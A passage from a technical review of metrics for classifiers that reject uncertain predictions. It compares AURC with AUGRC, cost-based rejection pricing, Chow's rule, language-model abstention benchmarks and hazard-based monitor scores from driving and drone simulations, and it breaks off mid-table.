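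In practice, the measures differ in how much a confident error counts. Once the evaluator has accepted an error, it stays among the accepted predictions at every later step. With k accepted predictions, it adds 1/k to the accepted error rate, so its effect is largest when k is small, whereas it adds the same amount to εw at every step. With 10,000 predictions, an error ranked first adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error ranked in the middle, but only twice as much to the AUGRC.

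*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives −ln(1 − G) as the general formula for an error's weight in the AURC, where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence than the error. An error with higher confidence than half of the predictions has a weight of 0.69, and one with higher confidence than 99% of them has a weight of 4.6. The weight grows without limit as G approaches 1.

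This weighting can reverse a comparison between two rankings. Ranking A is the order in the example. Ranking B comes from another confidence score, which puts the same classifier's three errors in fifth, sixth and seventh place. Of the 21 possible pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, ranking A puts the wrong one higher in 6 and ranking B in 9. Ranking A is better by this count, and its AUGRC is lower, 0.120 against 0.150. But its AURC is higher, 0.224 against 0.197, because of the error in second place.

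Traub and colleagues construct a similar example with 20 predictions. In it, the AURC improves even though the classifier makes more errors and the scores separate them less well from the right answers. The AUGRC cannot do this, as their formula shows. In the notation used here, it is

AUGRC = (1 − A) × α × ε + ε²/2

where A is the probability that a random right prediction has a higher confidence than a random wrong one (the detector score known as AUROC). Raising either A or α lowers the result. For ranking A the formula gives 0.105. The average over ten steps is slightly higher at 0.120, and the gap closes as the number of predictions grows.

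The AUGRC is also half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. The paper leaves out the word "half", but it is needed because when every prediction is wrong, this probability is 1 and the formula gives 1/2.

### What the experiments found

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three differed between the two metrics on five of the six datasets. To check whether this was due to the choice of test images, they repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set. The order under each metric was mostly stable.

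They examined one reversal closely, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One score came from DeepGamblers, a method that trains a network with an extra option to abstain. The other came from running a network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how uncertain the combined prediction was. DeepGamblers had the more accurate classifier and the better ordering, but the worse AURC. Much of the difference in AURC came from a handful of very confident errors among the 446 it made. The pictures behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label in the dataset. In such a case, the AURC partly measures labeling mistakes.

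But the headline result also reflects the choice of training settings, because in the main comparison the researchers used each metric both to rank the methods and to select some of their settings. On BREEDS, another of the six collections, one DeepGamblers score ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC. When the researchers used the same settings for both metrics, it ranked first by AURC and still second by AUGRC, so the jump from seventh to second came from the choice of settings. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score described above moved from eighth to third place whether or not the settings were the same.

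The experiments show that the choice of metric matters, but a change in ranking cannot show which metric is right. The AURC gives a coverage of 1% the same weight as a coverage of 90%, and at 1% a single error is a large share of the answers. This matters for a system that will answer only its easiest cases. Settings with low coverage contribute very little to the AUGRC, because εw can never exceed the coverage, so even someone who finds the AURC too sensitive to the most confident predictions could find the AUGRC not sensitive enough to them.

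Researchers had not settled on either area by late 2026. *ShiftGuard*, from November, still uses the AURC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both and defines generalized risk as the share of all images that the system accepts and misclassifies.

### A whole curve or one setting

A deployed system runs at one threshold, or at most a few. The two rankings of ten predictions show that the area under a curve may be a poor guide to how the system performs at those thresholds.

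| | Ranking A (errors 2nd, 9th, 10th) | Ranking B (errors 5th, 6th, 7th) |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.224 | 0.197 |
| AUGRC | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| Accepted error rate at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% |
| Accepted error rate at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 37.5% |

A hospital that needs answers for 80% of its patients should choose ranking A, despite its higher AURC. If 40% is enough, ranking B is better, despite its higher AUGRC. No single area can be used to choose the better ranking in both cases.

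This also happens with real data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which studies errors on critical classes, reports an experiment in which the method with the best area was not the best at the setting of interest. A method that does well at coverages of 50% to 70% can have a good area and still do worse than other methods at 80%.

The area under the curve is useful earlier, when researchers are developing a confidence score and do not know who will use it or at what threshold. Traub and colleagues recommend it for that stage, and suggest a partial area when some coverages are known to be irrelevant. A common compromise is to report a few points on the curve alongside the area. *ShiftGuard* gives the error rate among accepted outputs at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

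Many published monitors are reported at only one threshold. For example, the wrapper results on CICIDS18 give one rejection rate and one error rate for each system, so they do not show how the systems would behave with a stricter or looser threshold.

### Language models that decline to answer

Language models can also withhold an answer by replying that they do not know. The best-known test of this is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

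The firm publishes three figures:

- accuracy = correct answers/all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers/(incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions

The hallucination rate looks like an accepted error rate, but its denominator includes the questions the model declined and leaves out the ones it got right. It therefore measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

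The difference was large in the first results. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lower rates. It was wrong on about 22% of the questions (0.26 × 84%), so 58% of the answers it gave were wrong. Grok 4 had a much higher hallucination rate of 64%, but its accuracy was 39%. It was wrong on about 39% of the questions, so about half of the answers it gave were wrong. An answer from Haiku was therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than one from Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues call Haiku more reliable than models of similar accuracy, and that comparison is sound, because at equal accuracy a lower hallucination rate means fewer wrong answers.

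The models have improved a great deal since then. The next table uses version 1.1 of the test. The figures for the first three models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the firm's current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last two columns and the two entries marked "about" are calculated from the other figures. These calculations exclude partially correct answers from the number of answers, and rounding could shift the results by about a point.

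| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 46 | 4% | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 54 | 11% | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 48 | 50% | 17 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 67 | about 57% | 12 | 13 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers, both per question asked and per answer given, because it answers more of the questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. Argon has the lowest error rates in the table, but it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. The choice of model therefore depends on whether a reader wants the most correct answers or the fewest false ones.

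A model's score also depends on its effort setting, just as a classifier's error rate among accepted outputs depends on its threshold. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% at high effort, but Artificial Analysis gives it as 4% at medium effort.

The net score can hide these differences. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43, although Argon was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on about 8%, while Astra was right on 63% and wrong on about 19%. These figures predate a revision of the question set. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, and corrected others, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

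A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0 and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues note that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their first test. Its error rate among accepted outputs would be undefined, because it gives no answers.

This test also cannot measure the error drop or the rejection precision. With a monitored classifier, an evaluator can look up the rejected labels and count how many were wrong (φm) and how many were right (φc). When a language model replies that it does not know, there is no withheld answer to look up. The evaluator can count the abstentions, which correspond to φ, but cannot divide them into errors avoided and correct answers lost.

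This limits what the hallucination rate can show about a model's caution. If every abstention replaced a wrong answer and there were no partial answers, the rate would equal the share of errors that get through, which is 1 minus the error drop. But some abstentions replace guesses that would have been correct. Those abstentions prevent no errors, so the true share would be higher than the hallucination rate.

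Other tests of language models avoid this difficulty by separating the answer from the decision to abstain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies a confidence threshold to answers to scientific questions, which yields a full risk-coverage curve. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) counts all four outcomes and calculates the precision of abstaining, which is the rejection precision, and its recall, which is the error drop. For AA-Omniscience, an evaluator could repeat each declined question with an instruction to guess. That would give an estimate of φm and φc, but the changed instruction might lead the model to give a different answer from the one it would have given the first time.

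## The case for putting a price on errors and rejections

For every 1,000 predictions on the CICIDS18 traffic, adding an input checker to the random forest's adjusted threshold stopped about 17 more errors and caused about 147 more rejections. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection, which the four outcome probabilities don't measure. Some researchers therefore argue that an evaluator cannot rank two such monitors until someone gives rejections a weight relative to errors.

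In the simplest version, a wrong label that reaches the user costs 1, a rejection costs ρ (the Greek letter rho), and a right label that reaches the user costs nothing. The average cost per input is then:

cost = εw + ρφ

Only the relative price ρ matters, which is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an undetected error. If an undetected error costs a network's owner €500 on average and an analyst needs €10 worth of time to review a rejected record, ρ is 0.02. Normally, ρ lies between 0 and 1. If it were below 0, the owner would save money by rejecting every record, and if it were above 1, a wrong answer would cost less than a rejection, so rejecting would never be worthwhile.

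### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for deciding when to reject a prediction. Suppose a prediction has probability e of being wrong. Passing it on carries a penalty of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the expected penalty is e. Rejecting it carries a penalty of ρ either way. Rejecting is therefore better when e is greater than ρ. The decision on one input does not change the penalty for any other, so following this rule for every input also minimizes the total expected penalty.

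If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, e is 1 minus the winning probability, and the rule becomes a threshold:

reject when the winning probability is below 1 − ρ

If an error has a price of 1, a threshold on an accurate probability implies that a rejection has a price of one minus the threshold. A threshold of 0.99 implies that a rejection is a hundredth as bad as an error. The Florence group's experiments used a fixed threshold of 0.8, which implies a price of 0.2, so five rejections are as bad as one error. With only two classes, the winning probability is never below 0.5, so the rule never rejects an input if the price is above 0.5.

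Chow's rule depends heavily on accurate probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. The rule works best on ambiguous inputs, which resemble more than one class, and worst on novel ones, which are unlike the training data. When a monitor uses evidence other than the classifier's probabilities, evaluators need the price to judge its results rather than to set its threshold.

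### Comparisons that hold at any price

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, regard a cost function as the ideal measure where one exists, but accept that designing one for every problem may not be feasible. They therefore look for comparisons that come out the same at every price from 0 to 1. For two monitors on the same classifier, they find three:

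- If both reject the same number of predictions, the one that passes on more right answers is better.
- If both pass on the same number of right answers, the one that rejects more is better.
- If both pass on the same number of errors, the one that rejects less is better.

The second comparison holds even though rejections have a cost. Every prediction is either passed on and right, passed on and wrong, or rejected, so if two monitors pass on equally many right answers, the one with more rejections must let fewer errors through. Each of its extra rejections adds ρ to the total cost but replaces an error that would have added 1.

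All three follow from a different way of writing the cost. Since φ = 1 − αw − εw:

cost = ρ(1 − αw) + (1 − ρ)εw

Because neither ρ nor 1 − ρ is negative, a monitor never costs more than another if it delivers at least as many right answers and no more wrong ones. The choice between the two random forest monitors still depends on the price, because the adjusted threshold alone delivers more right answers than the wrapper (86.4% of inputs against 73.3%) but also more wrong ones (3.9% against 2.25%).

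### Three measures for one setting

Condessa and colleagues also wanted measures that work for a monitor at a single setting. One of their own methods, for labeling the pixels of an aerial image by land cover, has to run its whole computation again for each new rejection rate, which makes it expensive to plot a full curve. They propose three measures, which in the notation used here are:

| Measure | Formula | Their worked example | Wrapped random forest |
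|---|---|---|---|
| Nonrejected accuracy | αw/(1 − φ) | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| Classification quality | αw + φm | 0.65 | 0.850 |
| Rejection quality | (φm/φc)/(ε/α) | 3.67 | 5.6 |

Nonrejected accuracy is 1 minus the accepted error rate. Classification quality is the share of inputs on which the monitor accepts a right prediction or rejects a wrong one. Rejection quality is the ratio of wrong to right predictions among the rejections, divided by the same ratio among all predictions. This equals the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects divided by the share of right predictions that it rejects. Random rejection scores 1, and the input checker that did worse than chance with naive Bayes scores 0.21.

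In the worked example, the monitor rejects 20% of the inputs. The other figures are enough to recover all four outcomes:

- αw = 0.625 × 0.80 = 0.50
- εw = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30
- φm = 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15
- φc = 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05

The classifier's error rate is therefore 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45, and its accuracy is 0.55. The rejection quality is (0.15/0.05)/(0.45/0.55) = 3.67, which matches the published value.

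The same steps work for any monitor. Condessa and colleagues prove the general result that nonrejected accuracy, classification quality and the rejection probability together determine the whole table, so rejection quality adds no information. Rejection quality can also mislead on its own because, as they acknowledge, it is infinite for any monitor that rejects at least one error and no correct answers.

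Classification quality looks independent of price, but it isn't. Its shortfall from 1 is εw + φc, and since φc = φ − ε + εw:

1 − classification quality = 2(εw + φ/2) − ε

The part in brackets is the cost at ρ = 0.5. For a given classifier, the monitor with the highest classification quality therefore has the lowest cost when a rejection costs half as much as an error. This explains why the wrapper lowers the random forest's classification quality even though it stops four fifths of the errors. Without a monitor, classification quality equals accuracy, which is 0.877. With the wrapper it falls to 0.850, because more than half of the predictions the wrapper rejects are correct. Condessa and colleagues use the peak of classification quality to choose the best rejection rate on their test images, but that rate is best only for a user who considers one error as bad as two rejections.

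### The break-even price

For a user with a different price, Condessa and colleagues define relative optimality, β, which compares a monitor with a reference monitor. If the new monitor rejects more than the reference:

β = 1 + 2 × (change in αw)/(change in φ)

If all the additional rejections are of wrong answers, αw does not change and β is 1, the best case. If they are all of correct answers, αw falls by as much as φ rises and β is −1. The new monitor provably has a lower cost exactly when ρ is less than (β + 1)/2.

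Because αw, εw and φ add up to 1, this limit, (β + 1)/2, is the fall in εw divided by the rise in φ, or the number of errors avoided per additional rejection. For the input checker on the random forest, it is (3.90 − 2.25)/(24.45 − 9.71), or about 0.11, so the checker is worth adding only if an error is more than about nine times as bad as a rejection. The Florence group advises keeping the precision "high enough" but gives no number. The limit supplies one, because the precision of the added rejections has to be higher than ρ.

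The most important reference is the classifier with no monitor at all, which rejects nothing and costs ε. A monitor is cheaper if:

εw + ρφ < ε

Subtracting εw from both sides leaves ρφ < φm, and dividing by φ gives:

ρ < φm/φ

The right-hand side is the rejection precision, the share of rejections that were errors. It is therefore the break-even price of a rejection, below which having the monitor is better than not having it. Condessa and colleagues plot this limit for their aerial image at every rejection rate, although they calculate it from β.

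For the wrapped random forest, the break-even price of a rejection is 98/223, or about 0.44, so the wrapper is worth using if an error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a rejection. The monitor for the decision tree on UNSW is worth using at any price below 0.6, although Zoppi and colleagues call it undesirable that only 60% of its rejections were errors. At ρ = 0.2, it avoids errors worth 0.074 per input and adds rejections worth 0.025.

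There is another alternative to a monitor, which is to remove the classifier and send every input to the analyst or fallback system. This costs ρ per input. A monitored classifier is cheaper if εw + ρφ < ρ, which rearranges to:

ρ > εw/(1 − φ)

A monitored classifier is worth using only if the price of a rejection, as a fraction of the price of an error, lies between the classifier's accepted error rate and its rejection precision. Below that range, rejecting everything is better, and above it, rejecting nothing is better. For the wrapped random forest, the range is from 0.032 to 0.44.

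If a monitor does worse than chance, its accepted error rate is higher than its rejection precision, so no price makes it better than both using no monitor and rejecting everything. For the input checker on naive Bayes, the price would have to be below 0.07 to make it better than no monitor and above 0.325 to make it better than rejecting everything.

### Pricing the two wrapped classifiers

The cost formula can also compare monitors on different classifiers. On CICIDS18, the wrapped logistic regression is cheaper than the wrapped random forest if:

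0.011 + 0.761ρ < 0.025 + 0.223ρ

This gives 0.538ρ < 0.014, so ρ has to be below about 0.026, which means an error would have to be more than 38 times as bad as a rejection.

The following table gives the cost per 1,000 inputs at several prices, with an undetected error as the unit.

| Option | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 123 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
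| Wrapped random forest | 27 | 47 | 92 | 137 |
| Wrapped logistic regression | 19 | 87 | 239 | 392 |
| Reject everything | 10 | 100 | 300 | 500 |

At ρ = 0.01, the wrapped logistic regression costs less than the wrapped forest, but rejecting everything costs even less. The same is true at every price below 0.026, because these prices are also below the accepted error rates of both systems. The wrapped logistic regression is therefore not the best of the four options at any price, even though it has the lowest εw of the three that give any answers.

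An owner could not see this from rejection precision alone. The wrapped logistic regression has a rejection precision of about 0.31, so at ρ = 0.2 its wrapper is well worth having if the owner has no other classifier. But an owner who could install the random forest should compare the wrapped logistic regression with the forest instead, which is cheaper even without a monitor once ρ exceeds about 0.15.

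### Scoring a model by its value

Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, use the same idea but count gains instead of costs. A right answer is worth 1, a rejection is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −k. The average value per input is:

value = αw − kεw

A value of zero means the model is no more useful than sending everything to the fallback, usually a person, and a negative value means it does harm. On this scale, a rejection scores 1 less than a right answer and an error scores k + 1 less, so the relative price ρ is 1/(k + 1). Value and cost therefore rank systems the same way. Chow's threshold, 1 − ρ, becomes k/(k + 1), the threshold that Sayin and colleagues derive. If k = 4, the relative price is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8.

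They use this formula to argue that accuracy already assumes how much worse an error is than a rejection. When k is 0, an error is no worse than a rejection, so there is no reason to reject anything, and the value equals the accuracy. An evaluator who picks a model by accuracy and only afterwards adds a threshold has picked it using a k that almost nobody would choose.

To see whether this matters in practice, they tested text classifiers at values of k from 0 to 10, with the threshold k/(k + 1). The table shows results for two models that sort Amazon reviews by sentiment, on the part of the data labeled "Books". The logistic regression model has an accuracy of 0.704, and the neural network 0.742. The last two columns show results after temperature scaling, a simple correction that brings a model's probabilities closer to its real success rate.

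| k | Equivalent ρ | Logistic regression | Neural network | Logistic regression, corrected | Neural network, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.408 | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.484 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.228 | 0.254 | 0.234 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.102 | −0.160 | 0.111 | −0.011 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.022 | −0.869 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The neural network is more accurate, and it has the higher value as long as an error is at most twice as bad as a right answer is good. When an error is four times as bad (k = 4), the network has the lower value, and without the correction its value is negative. It gives high probabilities to many of its wrong answers, so they pass the threshold.

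The correction removes nearly all of the harm but does not restore the original order. The large negative values therefore come mainly from trusting bad probabilities, and a designer who chose the threshold on validation data could avoid most of them by rejecting more. The reversal at k = 4 is better evidence that accuracy is a poor guide, because it remains after the correction. At k = 8, both corrected models are worth so little that their order hardly matters.

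Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), a team from the Florence group and the University of Trento, have since applied the same approach to critical systems in *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*. They tested classifiers for intrusion detection, failure prediction and error detection, and found that a score that includes costs often leads to a different choice of classifier than standard metrics do.

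### When nobody knows the price

The usual objection is that nobody knows the costs. Sayin and colleagues concede that they can be hard to estimate, but argue that leaving them out is still a choice, because using accuracy amounts to setting k = 0. This is a good reply to someone who reports only accuracy, but a weaker one to someone who publishes all four outcome probabilities, since these assume no costs and readers can apply their own.

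A rough estimate is often enough. Suppose a network's owner knows only that an undetected error is between 3 and 30 times as bad as a rejection. The price of a rejection is then between 0.033 and 0.33. Across that range, the wrapped random forest is better than either using no monitor or rejecting everything. The estimate does not settle whether to add the input checker to the adjusted threshold, because the break-even price of 0.11 falls inside the range. To decide, the owner needs to find out whether an error is more or less than nine times as bad as a rejection.

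Sayin and colleagues recommend testing models over a range of plausible costs for similar reasons. They also report that, in their experience with business software, they have never met a product manager who gave right and wrong answers equal and opposite weights. This is anecdotal, but it suggests the people who use these systems have some idea of the costs.

A single price is also too simple when some errors are worse than others. Labeling an attack "normal" may be far more harmful than labeling normal traffic "attack". Sayin and colleagues therefore give each type of error its own cost and each label its own threshold. If a correct label is worth 1, a false alarm −1 and a missed attack −10, the monitor should accept "normal" when the probability that it is correct is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and "attack" when that probability is above 1/2.

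A comparison of classifiers should account for rejection as well as weight the errors. In the same experiments on the "Books" reviews, with one type of error weighted 10 times as heavily as the other, a neural network with four hidden layers had the lowest weighted error when every model had to classify every review. When the models could reject reviews, the network's value was −0.28, while logistic regression's was 0.22.

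The price of a rejection can vary too. The formula assigns the same cost to the first rejection of the day as to the thousandth, although an analyst who can review 100 records may have to leave the next 100 unread. It also assumes that the fallback handles every rejected input equally well. Inputs that are hard for a classifier may also be hard for people, so ρ should include the cost of human mistakes. A price that suits a road-sign reader can't be assumed to suit an aircraft.

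### When an error can injure someone

Every threshold implies a rate of exchange between errors and rejections, even where an error could injure or kill and many people would object to setting a price. If a pedestrian detector has accurate probabilities and its designers choose a threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.999, they have accepted more missed pedestrians in return for less unnecessary braking, whether or not they wrote down a price. The trade-off is unavoidable, but the choice doesn't show that the designers believe an injury is worth a hundred sudden stops, since they may have chosen the threshold for other reasons, such as a legal standard. A price per wrong label is also a crude measure of injury, because the harm depends on what happens after the label leaves the monitor.

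The main alternative to setting prices is to set a limit on the probability of failure. Khokhar and colleagues write that, for a critical component, this probability should be provably lower than a specific threshold. A designer would then look for the monitor that meets the limit with the fewest rejections. This avoids putting a price on injury, and regulators can defend the limit by comparing it with risks that people already accept.

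But a classifier's owner can meet a limit on εw by discarding labels at random, a weakness that a price does not have. Suppose the limit for the network is 20 errors per 1,000 inputs, and the wrapped random forest fails because it lets through 25. Its owner could pass by discarding a fifth of the accepted labels at random. On average, this would remove 5 errors and about 150 right answers, adding about 155 rejections. Under the cost formula, the random rejections would lower the total cost only if an error cost more than about 31 rejections, and in that case rejecting everything would lower it further.

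## The case for measuring hazard and availability in the whole system

A pedestrian detector can miss someone on the sidewalk or someone stepping in front of the car. The first error probably changes nothing, while the second may kill someone. The four outcome probabilities include each miss as one error, and a fixed penalty per error gives both the same weight. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose scoring a monitor by what the vehicle or machine does after the prediction. They measure how much danger the monitor removes, how much remains, and how much of the machine's task goes undone because of the monitor.

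### Safety return and mission return

The designers score the state of the machine and its surroundings in two ways at every step. The safety reward is based on the system's hazard analysis and is very low if, for example, a car has hit someone. The mission reward measures progress on the task, such as whether the car is moving.

A prediction at step t affects the states that follow, up to the last step, T. Its two returns are the sums of the rewards for those states:

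- safety return = safety reward at step t + 1 + … + safety reward at step T
- mission return = mission reward at step t + 1 + … + mission reward at step T

The evaluator needs these returns for the classifier alone, for the classifier with its monitor, and for an imaginary classifier that is always right. Averaging over the inputs the system will meet gives three metrics:

- Safety Gain = safety return with the monitor − safety return without it
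- Residual Hazard = safety return of a perfect classifier − safety return with the monitor
- Availability Cost = mission return without the monitor − mission return with it

Safety Gain is negative if the monitor causes more danger than it prevents. Adding Safety Gain to Residual Hazard cancels the return with the monitor:

Safety Gain + Residual Hazard = safety return of a perfect classifier − safety return without the monitor

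This sum is the danger from the classifier alone, so it corresponds to ε in the table of outcomes. It must be the same for every monitor tested on the same classifier and inputs, so readers can use it to check published figures.

Nobody can calculate the exact returns of a real car, because that would require knowing how every possible situation unfolds. Evaluators estimate them from labeled data or a simulator, and both methods rely on assumptions about the system.

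### The four outcomes as a special case

For a classifier, the simplest estimate sets the safety return to 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong prediction and to 1 otherwise. It sets the mission return to 0 if the monitor rejects a correct prediction and to 1 otherwise.

| Outcome | Safety return without monitor | Safety return with monitor | Mission return without monitor | Mission return with monitor |
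|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, passed on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, rejected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, passed on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The monitor raises the safety return only when it rejects a wrong prediction, so Safety Gain equals φm. A perfect classifier would always have a safety return of 1, so Residual Hazard equals εw. The monitor lowers the mission return only when it rejects a correct prediction, so Availability Cost equals φc. For the wrapped random forest on network traffic, Safety Gain is 0.098, Residual Hazard is 0.025 and Availability Cost is 0.125. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use this reduced form in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* for software that finds runways in aircraft camera images.

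The ones and zeros reveal what the four-outcome table takes for granted:

- Every error that gets through does the same harm. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a "speed limit 30" sign as "speed limit 20" is less serious than reading a stop sign as "speed limit 30".
- A rejection never causes danger.
- Rejecting a wrong prediction costs no availability. Yet a car that brakes because its monitor caught an error has still stopped.
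- Each input stands alone. A sign misread in one picture counts in full even if the next picture corrects it.

Unlike a moving vehicle, a network whose analysts later review the rejected records comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, although some attacks do more harm than others.

### Checker coverage

Software engineers were measuring the performance of error detectors long before they used them to monitor neural networks. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) studies systems in which a "primary" component does the work and a "checker" looks for errors in its output. The checker's coverage is the probability that it raises an alarm, given that the primary has failed. In the notation used here, coverage is φm/ε, the error drop.

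In Popov and Strigini's example, the primary calculates the sine of a number to within 5%. A simple checker can raise an alarm whenever the result is greater than 1, because a sine never is. But it will miss a result of 0.3 when the right answer is 0.8. They call a checker "partial" if its specification leaves gaps like this to keep the checker simple.

They list the same four outcomes as the table but set false alarms aside for lack of space. They note, however, that designers of safety checkers may accept frequent false alarms to reduce the risk of an undetected failure. Neither coverage nor an error drop reported alone can show whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

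Guerin and colleagues object instead that this model treats each output as either a success or a failure, and that this alone determines the harm. This suits a sine function, but an object detector may find only three of the five people in a picture. That output is partly right, and the danger depends on where the other two people are standing.

### A pedestrian in front of a simulated car

Guerin and colleagues built a scene in CARLA, a driving simulator, to see how much the scoring matters. A car drives along a city street until a pedestrian suddenly appears from between parked cars. A neural network checks the camera images for pedestrians, and an emergency brake stops the car if the network detects one in a zone ahead. The monitor also triggers the brake if the image contrast is too low or if detected objects appear inconsistently from one image to the next. They ran the scene 53 times,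 for 220 steps each, and disturbed the images with smoke, rain, sun flare and other faults.

They then scored the same monitor in two ways.

| Scoring | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By collisions and time moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor performs well in the first row. The detector is wrong on 24.7% of the pictures, the monitor catches 76% of those errors, and 74% of its rejections are useful. In the second row, the monitor prevents only half of the accidents, about 4 out of 8. These counts are small, since 0.075 is 4 runs out of 53. The monitor also removes 80% of the driving time, or about 176 of the 220 steps in an average run.

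Availability differs because braking ends the simulated run. When the evaluator counts detection errors, a false alarm loses one picture, but in the simulation an alarm at step 20 loses the remaining 200 steps. The monitor rejects about a quarter of all pictures, and the first rejection ends the run whether or not the detector was wrong.

The difference in safety probably arises because most detection errors are harmless. An error is dangerous only if someone is in the car's path and the car is not already stopping. A monitor can therefore catch three quarters of the errors and still miss many of the dangerous ones.

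The second row depends on the simulated brake as well as on the monitor. Guerin and colleagues assume that the car stops within one step and never restarts. A real car could restart after a false alarm, which would lower the Availability Cost, but it would also need some distance to stop, which might lower the Safety Gain. A designer could alter both figures without changing the monitor, for example by making the car slow down instead of stopping.

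### A drone looking for a place to land

The same researchers' second experiment shows how a rejection can create danger. When a drone over a city can no longer determine its position, a neural network labels each part of a camera image with a category such as road, building or tree. The software picks out circular landing sites that seem free of roads and buildings. The monitor rechecks the best candidate at full image resolution. If it finds anything forbidden there, it rejects the site and the software tries the next one. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, which may be above a road.

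Guerin and colleagues tested this on 420 images (70 originals and five altered versions of each). The monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 and a Residual Hazard of 0.195 when they scored each candidate site, but 0.108 and 0.212 when they scored the safety of the site finally chosen.

The fall from 0.805 to 0.108 exaggerates the difference because the two scores use different scales. The first pair adds up to 1, so 0.805 is an error drop, meaning that the monitor rejects about 80% of the unsafe candidates. The second pair adds up to 0.320, so the monitor removes only about 34% of the hazard from the final choice (0.108/0.320).

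Guerin and colleagues attribute the gap to wrong rejections. Scoring by candidate leaves these rejections out, but when the monitor rejects a good site, the drone may end up somewhere worse. The effect is clearer in an earlier paper on the same drone, *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, where Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) also tried stricter monitors, which reject a site when the network is unsure what is there. The table shows two results for images with shifted pixels.

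| Monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Safety Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution check alone | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Strictest combination | 82.1% | 26.7% | 0.053 |

The stricter monitor has a larger drop in errors but less than half the Safety Gain of the other monitor. On images with motion blur, the full-resolution check rejected 94% of the unsafe sites but also half of the safe ones, and its Safety Gain was only 0.026. On images with altered brightness, however, one of the stricter monitors raised the Safety Gain from 0.144 to 0.164.

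Wrong rejections do so much harm here because the parachute is a poor fallback. On the unaltered images, the landing software without a monitor improves the hazard score by 0.502 compared with parachuting on the spot, and the full-resolution check adds another 0.144. A monitor that rejected every site would have a perfect error drop but a Safety Gain of −0.502, because the drone would always open its parachute where it was.

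### Dangerous misses and harmless ones

An evaluator without a simulator can still partly measure hazard by counting only the errors that could cause an accident. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, do this for a monitor based on fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be true to a degree. The monitor's human-readable rules relate driving conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to the reliability of a car's object detector.

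The first evaluation counted every picture in which the detector missed an object as an error. The monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.0175, a Residual Hazard of 0.397 and an Availability Cost of 0.0145. It therefore rejected about 3.2% of the pictures, and 55% of its rejections were useful, compared with 41% for random rejection. The monitor detects errors, but it rejects too few pictures to remove many errors.

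They then counted only missed cars in a zone directly ahead, where a miss could cause a collision with a stopped car. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Hazardous misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 4 of 10 |
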